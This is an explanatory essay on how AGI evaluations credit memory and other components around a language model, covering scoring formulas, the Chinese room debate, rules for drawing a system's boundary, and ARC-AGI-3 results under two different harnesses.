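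| An exact short sequence | 1 | Repeat a phone number or a limerick | 48 hours' worth |
| A set, in any order | 1 | List 10 to 20 words | 48 hours' worth |
| A design | 1 | Redraw a labelled circuit diagram | 48 hours' worth |

Some of the items have exact pass marks. For the set of words, the system must recall at least 90% of the words, and at least 90% of the words it lists must be right. With a set of 20 words, it could forget two, wrongly add two others, and still pass.

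Hendrycks and colleagues mostly express the delay as an amount of experience, which suits a model with fixed weights because nothing in it fades over time. Two days of uninterrupted speech at 200 words a minute is 576,000 words. That would overflow GPT-4o's 128,000-token context window, but a larger window might hold it all, and the system would then be rereading the material instead of remembering it. To rule this out, they require testers to ask the questions in a new session. Testers must also disable external tools.

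Under both rules, GPT-5 was in the same position as the assistant whose store the operator erased overnight, so it could hardly have scored above zero. An engineer could have predicted this without running the test. Testers will learn more from the battery once they have a system that updates itself, because they can then use the different items to find out what it keeps and what it loses.

The same items would work equally well in a black-box test, and only the rule on permitted aids makes this a component-level test. Similar rules elsewhere in the battery forbid tools in the arithmetic tests and internet search in the tests of how often a model invents facts.

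### Products that remember

By 2025 ChatGPT could save facts about a user and bring them into later conversations. The testing note for the set of memory storage tests gives internet search as its only example of an external tool, so it is unclear whether a product's built-in memory also counts as one. The zero suggests that the testers either left such a feature off or did not count it, since the feature is designed to remember details such as a user's preference for the Oxford comma.

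Such features have improved since then. Reece (2026), a software developer, accepts that AGI means AI that learns continuously, but finds the memory of current products "almost indistinguishable from learning". Reece's coding assistant keeps 7 megabytes of notes in small text files. At six characters a word, that is more than a million words, so the harness has to choose which notes to give the model. This is one user's impression, and Reece did not test the assistant after fixed delays, but the notes serve the kind of function that the preference and procedure items describe.

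In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the framework still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% is therefore a result for a 2025 model and should not be used as an estimate for 2026 systems. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better in a harness that lets it act as an agent, "especially for memory", but doubted that it would reach 100% in every ability. That was a guess, and it assumes that the test permits the use of a harness.

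### The case against workarounds

When a system uses a strength to cover a weakness, Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion". They describe two examples, both involving memory.

People sometimes make up for a model's lack of long-term storage by giving it a very long context, such as an entire codebase. "A Definition of AGI" describes this as inefficient and expensive, and says it can overload the mechanism the model uses to pick out relevant information. An assistant that collected 50,000 tokens a day and kept them all in its context would be taking in a million tokens per call by the twentieth day.

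The other example is retrieval from an outside store, which *A Definition of AGI* argues hides two separate weaknesses. A model may fail to reliably produce a fact it learned in training, and a search covers up that failure. The model also has no lasting, updatable record of its own dealings with people. The paper accepts that engineers can connect retrieval to private documents, but argues that this is still only looking up facts in a database, and no substitute for the "holistic, integrated memory" that real learning needs.

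The argument about long contexts is mostly about performance. It gives good reason to expect trouble when a system relies on a growing transcript, but it applies less to a notes file, since engineers use notes and retrieval to avoid feeding in the whole transcript each time. The argument about retrieval is less clear. If "integrated" means that the system should apply a correction in a new setting without a prompt, the battery already has items for that, and a tester could run them with the notes connected. If it means that the memory must be inside the model however well the notes work, then architecture becomes a requirement, which would need a separate argument.

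Testers could run the battery once with the store connected and once without it, and report both results. Comparing them would show how much of a system's memory depends on the store, and readers could decide which result matters for AGI.

### An adapter and a notes file

Hendrycks and colleagues would accept as long-term memory a LoRA adapter that changes continually as the system gains experience. The adapter leaves the original table of weights, W, unchanged and adds a correction to it, so the model computes with W + BA, where A and B are much smaller tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. A correction of rank 8, a typical small size, needs only 65,536.

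An engineer can save an adapter's numbers in a file, copy them, delete them, or load a different set for each user. The same is true of notes, so being outside the original model cannot be what disqualifies them. Notes enter the context as text, where they take up room and the model has to process them, whereas an adapter takes up no room in the context and changes the calculation itself on every call, without anyone having to search for anything.

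This could well lead to differences in behaviour. A system with an adapter might apply a preference where a search of the notes would find nothing relevant, while a system with notes might be better at repeating a phone number exactly. Testers can look for such differences with the battery's own items. If the two systems did equally well on every item, a rule that allowed the adapter and banned the notes would need some other justification.

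Mixed designs are even harder to classify. A harness could keep a thousand adapters on disk, one for each client, and search a list for the right one when a client logs in. The memory would be in weights, but the system would depend on retrieval to use it. The instruction to disable external tools does not make clear whether a tester should switch off that search.

### What a zero does to the total

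A full score for long-term memory storage would raise GPT-5's total from 57 points to 67 out of 100, which is still too low to count as AGI on this test. GPT-5 also scored below the maximum in seven other abilities, which account for the other 33 points it lacks.

A zero for long-term memory storage could keep a later system from counting as AGI, because Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term for a score of 100%. A system with full marks in the other nine abilities and no storage would score 90% and fail. If storage were worth 1% of the total, the system would score 99%, and if it were worth half, 50%, but it would fail either way. The choice of weights affects only how close to AGI a failing system appears. A system that missed only the single point for musical judgement would also fail, although most people would accept that a tone-deaf professor is generally intelligent.

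The paper compares intelligence to the horsepower of an engine, which is limited by its weakest part. An otherwise perfect engine with no fuel pump delivers no power, but a system with no long-term memory storage can still get a total score of 90%. The paper acknowledges that such a system would suffer from a form of "amnesia", having to learn its context again in every interaction, and recommends publishing all ten scores along with the total.

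Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the formula instead. With s₁ to s₁₀ for the ten scores, each as a percentage, the general form is:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

The number p controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls towards 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. At p = −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

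A geometric mean is zero if any of the scores is zero, so GPT-5 gets 0% overall. Fourati reports 16% only because the calculation replaces a zero with 10^−6 to avoid that result. Using 10^−12 instead would give about 4%, so the figure depends on a number unrelated to GPT-5's performance.

Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1 to avoid relying on a single value. GPT-4 then scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. Fourati started from a slightly earlier total of 58% for GPT-5. Fourati defends the method by pointing out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which were about 10% and 18% for two versions of the model. This is weak support because the percentage of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard the puzzle makers made them, so there is no reason to expect it to match an average over ten abilities.

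The geometric mean fits the engine analogy better, but it makes the rule on aids far more important. If a grader let GPT-5 use saved preferences and gave it the one point for following them, its ordinary total would rise from 57% to 58%, but its geometric mean would rise from 0% to about 49%.

How the testers divide up the abilities matters just as much. Reynolds notes that CHC theory has a single broad ability covering both long-term storage and retrieval. If graders combined the two into one ability worth 20 points, GPT-5 would score 4, it would have no zeros, and its geometric mean would again be about 49%. Dividing the abilities more finely lowers scores instead. When Fourati calculated geometric means within each ability, GPT-5's reasoning score fell from 70% to 19% because it had scored zero on one small part, adapting to rules that change without warning.

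### Scoring a cluster instead of a checklist

Reynolds thinks the problem is treating intelligence as a checklist. The alternative comes from the philosophy of biology, where some philosophers define a species as a homeostatic property cluster. Members of a species share many properties, none of them required, and mechanisms such as reproduction and common ancestry keep those properties together. On this view, general intelligence is a set of abilities plus whatever keeps them working together under stress. A tester should therefore give more weight to abilities that support others and check that abilities last.

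Reynolds bases the weights on how closely each ability is tied to the general factor in people, then adjusts them for which abilities depend on others. An illustrative set gives 14% to reasoning, 13% each to knowledge and mathematics, and only 7% to memory storage. Applying these weights to the published scores raises GPT-5's total from 57% to about 64%. This is awkward because Reynolds had objected that equal weights undervalue memory. Reynolds calls the weights provisional and wants to replace them with weights based on experiments on AI systems.

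The proposed measures of stability penalise a lack of memory more heavily. One measures durable learning. The tester teaches the system something, checks immediately that it has learned it, and tests it again after 24 hours, 72 hours and a week, each time in a fresh session without tools. The score is the average share of the original result that the system keeps, so a system that kept 80%, 60% and 40% at the three delays would score 0.6. A second measure checks whether the pattern of strengths and weaknesses stays the same when conditions change, and a third checks whether errors become fewer over repeated attempts. Reynolds combines the three with a geometric mean. A system that scores 0.9 on the other two and 0.2 on durable learning gets 0.54, and one with no durable learning gets close to zero.

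Reynolds also proposes a way to tell a harmful workaround from a legitimate aid. The tester runs the system with all its aids, then with damaged ones (such as a database with 30% of its entries missing or corrupted), and then with none. If the score falls from 80% to 70% and then to 65%, the aids were adding to an ability the system already had. If it falls from 80% to 45% and then to 20%, they were substituting for an ability it lacked. Reynolds notes that people also use notebooks and calculators but can still function without them, though less efficiently.

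These numbers are invented examples, and the thresholds have yet to be set from data. The run with damaged aids is the most useful part of the proposal, because databases sometimes get corrupted and searches sometimes return the wrong entry. It would show whether a system notices that a note is missing or makes up an answer. The run without aids shows only that the system depends on them. An assistant whose memories are all in its notes will fail that run every time, even if the notes are always available in practice.

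Reynolds describes the whole procedure as black-box testing because it needs no access to the model's workings. But the tester must be able to switch aids off, and must decide beforehand what counts as an aid. Reynolds counts the context window as one, which goes further than Hendrycks and colleagues do.

One of Reynolds's predictions would be fairly easy to check. If two groups of models start out equally good at solving new multi-step problems, the group with little durable learning should lose more of that ability after 72 hours, in fresh sessions, than the group that retains what it learns. Reynolds accepts that if both groups held up equally well, the account of how memory supports reasoning would be wrong. The prediction looks doubtful for a stateless model, which should solve new problems of the same difficulty about equally often on any day, given a fresh session and the same instructions.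 A delay would hurt only if the problems drew on something the tester had taught it earlier.

### Objections to the rule on aids

GPT-5 took the test in its "Auto" mode, in which it sometimes writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This chain-of-thought reasoning also looks like a contortion, since the model uses its skill with text to make up for weakness in logic. If testers ban notes because they are a workaround, it seems inconsistent to allow this one. Expense can't explain the different treatment, because long chains of reasoning are expensive too.

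The best way to defend the rule is to ask what each item should measure, instead of whether an aid is a workaround. A reasoning item should measure whether the system can get from the premises to the conclusion. A system that writes out its steps still has to find them, much as a person does with pencil and paper. A storage item should measure whether the system itself retains something, and a system that retains nothing could pass if it were connected to a notes file. On this defence, testers should ban an aid only if it could produce the right answer for a system that lacks the ability being measured.

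That principle is workable, and it explains why testers disable search for factual questions. But it only helps once testers have decided whether they are measuring the model alone or the model together with its notes. If it is the model alone, the notes supply the answer from outside. Otherwise, saving the right line and finding it again is how the system remembers, just as writing out steps is how it reasons.

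Another objection concerns what a score of 100% means. The modest claim that any system with full marks is an AGI is fairly plausible, but treating GPT-5's 57% as a measure of the distance still to go requires the much stronger claim that every AGI would get full marks. An AI system might do everything an educated adult can do for decades, with its memories in a database, and still score only 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they set out to compare AI with humans, the only general intelligence anyone has seen, and that a profile of human abilities is useful for that even if some machines reach the same results by other means. This is a fair defence of the profile, but it does not justify refusing to call the system with the database an AGI.

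The most far-reaching objection is that a system may be generally intelligent even if none of its parts is. In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, an alien species lives in packs of wolf-like animals that exchange thoughts by high-pitched sound. One animal alone is about as clever as a wolf, but a pack of four or five is a person who can hold a conversation with a human. An AI system could likewise have several parts that achieve little separately but together think as well as a human. A tester who isolated the parts would find no general intelligence in any of them.

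Under Hendrycks and colleagues' ban on external tools, a tester could examine all the members of a pack together and disable only the things the pack uses, because the ban does not require taking a system apart. But this reply works only if the tester can tell a member from a tool. That is easy with the animals, because each one plainly takes part in the thinking. A database of past conversations does not think, but neither does the part of a brain that stores a memory until something calls it up, so the database is not a tool merely because it only stores things.

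## Should the language model or the whole system be tested?

Burnell and colleagues propose to test a system together with everything its makers have built into it, so they do not need to distinguish members from tools. Their framework divides general intelligence into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition.

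The framework defines each faculty by what a system accomplishes, so a notes file can count as memory. Burnell and colleagues include prospective memory, which is remembering to do something at the right time, in their list of memory abilities. Suppose a user asks an assistant on Monday to send a reminder on Friday. No model could do this alone, because a model computes only when something calls it. A harness with a timer can call the model on Friday and put Monday's request in the context.

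Under the framework, testers run the system on a wide range of tasks, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms in each of ten faculties. A system above the median in all ten would match at least half of the sample in each faculty. Burnell and colleagues want further scrutiny even of a system at the 99th percentile in all ten before anyone draws conclusions, because no practical sample captures everything people can do.

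The decision to ignore mechanism comes from DeepMind's earlier scale of AGI levels. In *Position*, better known as *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) examined nine definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them, the first of which was to focus on "capabilities, not processes". They agreed with Turing that what a machine can do is a separate question from whether it can think, and found the first much easier to measure. They added in a footnote that research into how neural networks work might one day let future definitions include measures of process.

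*Levels of AGI* ranks systems by how they compare with skilled adults. A "Competent AGI" reaches at least the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert AGI" the 90th and an "Exceptional AGI" the 99th. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT below all of these, at "Emerging AGI". Focusing on capabilities does not settle whether a test has measured the language model or the whole system, and the 2026 framework deals with that question separately.

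### What would a test of the model alone measure?

Burnell and colleagues give three reasons for not testing the core model on its own. Developers often keep the workings of new systems secret, the components may be hard to separate, and a score for the model alone would not represent how the system performs in use. They add that the human brain also consists of connected modules with different functions.

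Secrecy is a problem mainly for outsiders, since a company can run its own model in any harness. Some systems are easier to separate into parts than others. Deleting a folder of notes is simple, but a model that learned in training to run code while reasoning may behave oddly without a code tool. The argument about representativeness is stronger, though it depends on what the tester wants to know. A hospital that buys a finished assistant needs to know how the assistant performs, while a software company that plans to write its own harness has good reason to compare models.

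Nobody can test a language model without a harness, because something has to turn the question into a context and collect the output. In the notation used earlier, every test has a function B that builds the context, even if B only copies out the question. So what people call a test of the model alone is a test of a very simple system that stores nothing between calls.

Testers therefore have to choose a harness and say which one they chose. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) recommends holding the surrounding software constant when comparing models, and treating it as part of the system being tested when comparing complete agents. In both cases the report should list the tools, memory, retrieval, prompts and permissions. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) similarly recommends that researchers state which deployed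 configurations their evidence applies to when they make claims about alignment, meaning whether AI systems behave as people intend.

One could still try to give the model a score of its own by asking how well it does in the best harness anyone could build. If S(θ, h) is the score of a model with weights θ in harness h, then the model's score would be:

C(θ) = max S(θ, h), taken over every harness h in a permitted set H

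Each test gives only a lower bound on C. If a model scores 60 in one harness and 80 in another, C is at least 80, and a better harness may raise that bound. But if H contains every possible harness, C is the same for every model, because one harness would bypass the model and send each question to a better model or a person, giving every model the top score. So even someone who wants to rate the model alone must decide what a harness may contain.

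### The calculator problem

Burnell and colleagues acknowledge an awkward consequence of their approach. If the intelligence credited to a model depends on its harness, that is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

The calculator comparison fits some parts of a system better than others. People can manage without a calculator, as Reynolds pointed out, but an assistant without its notes file cannot recall Monday's conversation. That dependence alone does not prove that the notes are part of the assistant, since a diver depends completely on an air tank, which is still equipment and not part of the diver.

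Taking away all the tools would not solve the problem either, because Burnell and colleagues include tool use, under generation, among the abilities they want to measure. But a tool can spoil a task meant to isolate one faculty, as internet search does when the task tests memory for historical facts. Burnell and colleagues conclude that testers must consider tool access test by test, and that the people in the comparison group should at least have the same tools as the AI.

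Allowing people and machines to use the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but the test still doesn't measure what it originally did. If both may search the internet, a history quiz measures how well they search, not how much history they remember.

Aids can also remove the differences between people that the scoring relies on. Suppose a tester reads out 20 names and asks for them a day later. Without aids, people might recall between 3 and 15, and the tester could place a system on that scale. With notebooks, nearly everyone would get all 20. A system with a notes file would also get all 20, but its percentile would be close to zero because it would outperform almost nobody.

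A program and a person may also benefit unequally from the same tool. A program can run a hundred searches while a person reads the first page of results, and its developers may have trained it with that same search tool. Testers can give people a notebook, but some parts of a system, such as a larger context window, have no human equivalent.

The remedy is hardest to apply when the tools are AI. If both the system and the people in the comparison group can call a strong language model, the people can copy its answers, and the system will rarely beat them. Morris and colleagues left open whether the human group should have AI-powered aids, and suggested that the answer might vary by task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, they might prefer to compare it with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology, because that is the realistic alternative. This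 comparison is sensible for a decision about road safety, but it does not show how the car's abilities compare with those of an unaided person.

Running a system with and without its memory store shows how much the store contributes, and the same comparison works for other parts. *Gubernaut* (2026), which applies the DeepMind framework to an add-on that regulates an agent's behaviour, uses this paired design. The comparison does not settle whether the part's contribution belongs to the system or counts as outside help.

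### The man and the room

Philosophers have argued since 1980 about whether a whole system can have an ability that its central part lacks. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back, going only by their shapes. His answers look exactly like those of a native speaker, yet he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, since a computer running the same program would have nothing that he lacks.

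His immediate target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt, and storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program would answer that he did not, although the story never mentions this. Schank's supporters took such answers as evidence that the program understood the story.

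Many critics gave what Searle called the systems reply. They accepted that the man does not understand Chinese but argued that the whole system of man, rules, scratch paper and stored symbols does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the philosopher Georges Rey compared the man to a computer's central processor. The man is one part of the room, just as the language model is one part of a larger system, and in both cases people disagree about whether to examine the part or the whole.

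The room can also remember things that the man doesn't know. Suppose that on Monday someone passes in a message, in Chinese, saying that the new accountant is called Miriam. The rules tell the man to copy certain symbols onto a card and file it. On Tuesday someone asks for the accountant's name, and the rules lead him to the card. He copies the symbols and passes out the right answer. A tester who took him out of the room and questioned him in English would correctly find that he knew nothing about an accountant, but would be wrong to conclude the same about the room.

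The analogy between the man and the model is limited. Any patient clerk could replace the man without changing the answers, because all the knowledge of Chinese is in the rules. In a language model system, much of the knowledge is in the model's weights, so replacing the model with a much weaker one makes the system worse. The model is therefore more like the rule book, and the man corresponds to the chip that carries out the calculations. The systems reply can justify crediting an ability to the whole system, but it doesn't show that every part contributes equally.

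Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the stored symbols, do all the calculations in his head, and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger means. Searle argued that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, the system can't understand it either, because the system is now just a part of him.

The last step assumes that a part cannot have an ability that the whole person lacks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jack Copeland disputes this, pointing out that modules in our brains solve equations that let us catch a cricket ball, although most of us could not solve them ourselves. Block and another philosopher, David Cole, compare the memorising man to someone with multiple personalities, with two people in one head. Cole adds that if someone asks the room "How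 tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers do not describe Searle. If they express anybody's memories and opinions, they express somebody else's.

Searle had replied to an early version of this objection. He argued that the supposed Chinese speaker inside him knows only that one meaningless squiggle follows another, whereas he knows that the English stories are about restaurants and hamburgers. He also accused his critics of assuming without argument that the system understands. The charge is fair if they offer the systems reply as proof that the system understands. But they can also use the reply just to show that Searle hasn't proved the system lacks understanding. For that, they only need to question his inference that the system doesn't understand because the man doesn't.

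Searle also objected that if an input, an output and a program were enough for a mind, then the stomach would have one, because one can describe digestion as information processing. This is a problem for the view that every information processor is a mind, but not for a test of performance, which a stomach would fail because it cannot answer questions about a story.

The two sides disagree about understanding but not about performance. Searle grants that the room answers as well as a native speaker, and that the man does too once he has memorised the rules, so both would pass a black-box test.

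In the memorising argument, Searle moves the rules and stored symbols from the shelves into the man's head and treats the move as irrelevant to whether anyone understands. His argument therefore does not support accepting a name stored in a model's weights as a memory while rejecting the same name stored in a file. In his view, computation alone would produce no understanding in either case. Defenders of the extended mind, the view that a notebook can be part of a person's mind, also give little weight to location, though they draw a different conclusion.

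### Can behaviour show that a system is "unified"?

Definitions of AGI sometimes require a single system without saying what makes it single. *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, asks when a "single unified software system" will pass four tests. The system must do reasonably well in a Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, score well on the mathematics section of the SAT (a US college entrance exam), and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in less than 100 hours of play. More than 1,700 people have entered forecasts for a harder Metaculus version, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which includes assembling a detailed model car. Manifold's question of the same name copies that version's rules, including the requirement that the system be unified.

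The requirement that a system be "unified" is meant to exclude one "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above". Without it, a developer could write a separate program for each of the four tests and put them all behind a single text box. The rules illustrate "unified" with examples of behaviour, such as explaining the reasoning behind an SAT answer or reporting progress during a game.

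Those behaviours would not prove that a system was unified, because a fifth program could read the records of the other four and write a convincing commentary. Counting parts would not work either, because a single neural network trained only on the four tasks has no separate sub-systems, yet it might be useless for anything else.

Behaviour can still reveal the narrowness that the rule is meant to exclude. A tester could mention in conversation that a certain key opens a certain door, then start the game and see whether the system uses the information. Halfway through, the tester could ask the system what fraction of the rooms it has explored, then set an unannounced fifth task. A collection of specialised programs would need a prepared connection for each combination of abilities. Four abilities form only 6 pairs, but 100 form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

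A system that handles many unexpected combinations therefore fits the Metaculus rules' description of "a single system applicable to many problems", even if it contains a dozen separate programs. Someone who rejected it only for containing them would be making architecture a requirement, and would need to explain why the modules of the human brain are acceptable. In a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote, so the result could depend on which reading of "single system" they prefer.

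### Four conditions for drawing the boundary

If the whole system is to be tested, testers need a rule for where it ends. Four conditions could serve as a starting point:

- The testers and makers fix the configuration before the test begins.
- The makers did not write any part of the system for that test.
- No human helps the system during the test.
- The system under test is the same one that people use.

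The fixed configuration consists of the weights θ, the functions B and U, and the initial memory store s₁. The store may still change as the system works, but only through U. If a system updates its own weights, the testers would fix the training procedure instead of the weights. Fixing the configuration prevents engineers from adjusting the harness after seeing which questions the system got wrong.

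The rule against parts written for the test addresses the problem Block saw in his lookup table, whose programmers had thought of every clever answer beforehand. An engineer who has seen a game can put its rules into the harness, and the score then partly reflects what the engineer worked out. The rule is hard to apply to general tools that the makers chose because they expected the tools to help, and ARC Prize's harness rules have the same difficulty.

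To check whether the harness is supplying the answers, testers can set new tasks that the makers have not seen, as Burnell and colleagues recommend. They can also put a much weaker model in the same harness. If the score hardly falls, the answers probably came from the harness.

The ban on human help should still allow the system to ask for help. Morris and colleagues count knowing when to ask a person for help as an ability that general intelligence requires, and a test that cut off all contact with people would not measure it. Testers could let the system ask questions and score whether it asks at the right moments. In reply, they would give only the clarifications they would give people taking the same test.

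The condition about deployment is too strict. Morris and colleagues argue that demonstrating the required abilities should be enough, because a company may hold a system back for legal or safety reasons. They also recognise that a system may perform worse in use than it is able to. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert", but suggested that it might only be "Competent" in practice because most people could not write the prompts needed to get its best work. A better condition would require the tested system to be the one the claim is about. A company that calls its product AGI should submit that product, with its usual memory and limits, while a laboratory that makes the claim for an unreleased system should submit that system and describe its parts.

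| Part of the system | Fixed beforehand? | Not written for the test? | No human help? | Same system as in the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Only with a frozen copy of the web | Yes | Only if nobody can post answers | Yes, if the product includes it |
| Notes file | Yes, if the rules for using it stay the same | Yes, unless the makers put hints in it | Yes, unless someone edits it | Yes, if the product includes it |
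| Team of agents | Yes, if the models and roles stay the same | Only if the roles are general | Yes | Only if the product uses the same team |
| Hidden human | Possibly | Possibly | No | Possibly |

A search engine can meet all four conditions and still spoil a test of memory for facts. Whether a part belongs to the system is a separate decision from whether it should be available for a particular question. The source of the information helps decide whether to make the part available. A notes file that starts empty contains only what the system recorded from its own experience, so using it shows that the system kept something. A search engine finds web pages that other people wrote, and a different system with the same search engine could find them without having learned anything before. A tester who is measuring memory therefore has a reason to leave the notes on and turn the search off.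 Copying an encyclopedia into the notes file before the test would defeat the purpose of allowing the notes.

If the system is a team of agents, in which several model calls divide up the work, the tester has to decide whom to compare it with. A hundred agents may outperform one person for much the same reason that a company does. That doesn't justify excluding the team, since a group could be generally intelligent, as Vinge's packs are. But the tester should report how many agents the team used, how long they worked and what they cost, and check that the makers did not assign one agent to each section of the exam. A team that calls another company's model fails the first condition if that company updates the model during the test.

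The clearest case in which good performance is not enough is an assistant that secretly sends difficult questions to paid staff. Its makers could fix this arrangement in advance, use it for every kind of question, and sell the same service to the public, so only the ban on human help excludes it. Similarly, *Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues, classifies Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service that distributes small tasks to human workers, as "General Non-AI". The service can handle a wide range of tasks, but people do the thinking. A tester who looked only at the assistant's answers might never notice the staff, so someone has to inspect the system's connections or cut off the staff's access during the test.

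## How far do scores move when only the memory around the model changes?

Testers can measure how much a model's score depends on memory by keeping its weights fixed, changing what the harness stores, and running the test again, just as cutting off the hidden staff would show how much of the assistant's score came from them. The best-known comparison of this kind in 2026 used ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games on which GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

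### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small games, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and each turn presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine what earlier ones taught, so a player who forgets the earlier lessons will struggle.

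The score rewards players for completing levels in few actions. If a typical human needed h actions to complete a level and the AI needed a, the level score is (h/a)², with a cap slightly above 100%. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The game's score is a weighted average in which level two counts twice as much as level one, level three counts three times as much, and so on. Unfinished levels score zero, so a player who stops after the third of five levels can score at most 40%. Reasoning and tool calls, such as searching notes or running code, do not count as actions, so a model can do both for as long as the harness allows without lowering its score.

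ARC Prize got the human figures by paying members of the public to play each game once, usually about ten people per game, and kept only games that at least two of them finished. The baseline h is the median among players who completed the level. ARC Prize first used the second-best player, but changed this because one lucky early choice could set the baseline.

ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that a few people finished each one, not that an ordinary person finishes them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all 10 players finished one public game, but only 2 of 14 finished another. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

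There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models through their makers' servers, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. Official scores come from the semi-private set rather than the public one, because developers can prepare for games they have seen. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also requires model providers to agree not to retain data from the semi-private tests.

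Public and official scores are not interchangeable. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as materially easier than the private ones, while ARC Prize's later testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% officially, which fits the paper's description better, but one model's results are not enough to settle which description is right.

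### What each harness keeps

ARC Prize calls its two harnesses Standard and Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, a turn goes like this:

1. The game returns a new frame, and the harness adds it to the history as text.
2. The harness sends the model the history, which contains earlier frames and the model's own visible replies.
3. The model reasons privately, then replies with an action and any notes it wants to keep.
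4. The harness plays the action, saves the reply and discards the private reasoning.
5. If the history has passed 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest messages.

A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history has room for only about 42 frames. Notes last longer than that only if the model keeps copying them into new replies.

The Provider Adapter changes the last two steps. It sends the model's earlier private reasoning back with each request, in a provider-specific format that ARC Prize cannot read. When the conversation gets too long, it uses compaction instead of dropping the oldest messages. In the notation used earlier, the weights θ are the same in both harnesses, and only the functions B and U differ. The match isn't perfect because the instructions also differ. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, notes that the Standard harness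 includes a sentence inviting the model to write down any information to carry forward, and the Adapter does not.

### The two main comparisons

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that turning on retained reasoning and compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. The official score of 7.8% was not part of this comparison. OpenAI turned on both settings together, so the result does not show how much each contributed. The company also had an interest in the outcome, since it was explaining why its own model had done badly.

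In September, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra under both harnesses on the semi-private games, at six levels of reasoning effort (a setting for how much the model reasons before it replies).

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Gain in points | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
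| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two famous figures come from different effort levels. When both are at maximum effort, the score rises 36 points, from 62.7% to 98.6%. At low effort, it rises about 80 points. ARC Prize uses single runs, so the difference between 98.6% and 99.9% may be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a large gain at all six effort levels.

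Better memory also reduced the tokens and time Astra needed to solve games. Across 167 combinations of game and effort level that it solved under both harnesses, the Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. The games included both public and semi-private ones.

The bottom row of the table is the most puzzling. With reasoning effort set to "none", the Adapter should have little or no private reasoning to preserve, yet the score still rose by 61.5 points. Compaction, or some other difference between the two formats, probably accounts for most of that. Under the Standard harness, Astra also did better with no reasoning than with a little. Perhaps, with reasoning turned off, it did its thinking in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps. ARC Prize's figures don't establish this, but anyone could check it by measuring the length of the replies.

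### How 99.9% entered the AGI debate

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a footnote, OpenAI disclosed that it had changed two settings for Astra's run and said the changes did not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so part of the gap was due to Astra's memory setup. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the two figures spread widely, including in TNW's own early coverage. With the Standard harness for both models, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

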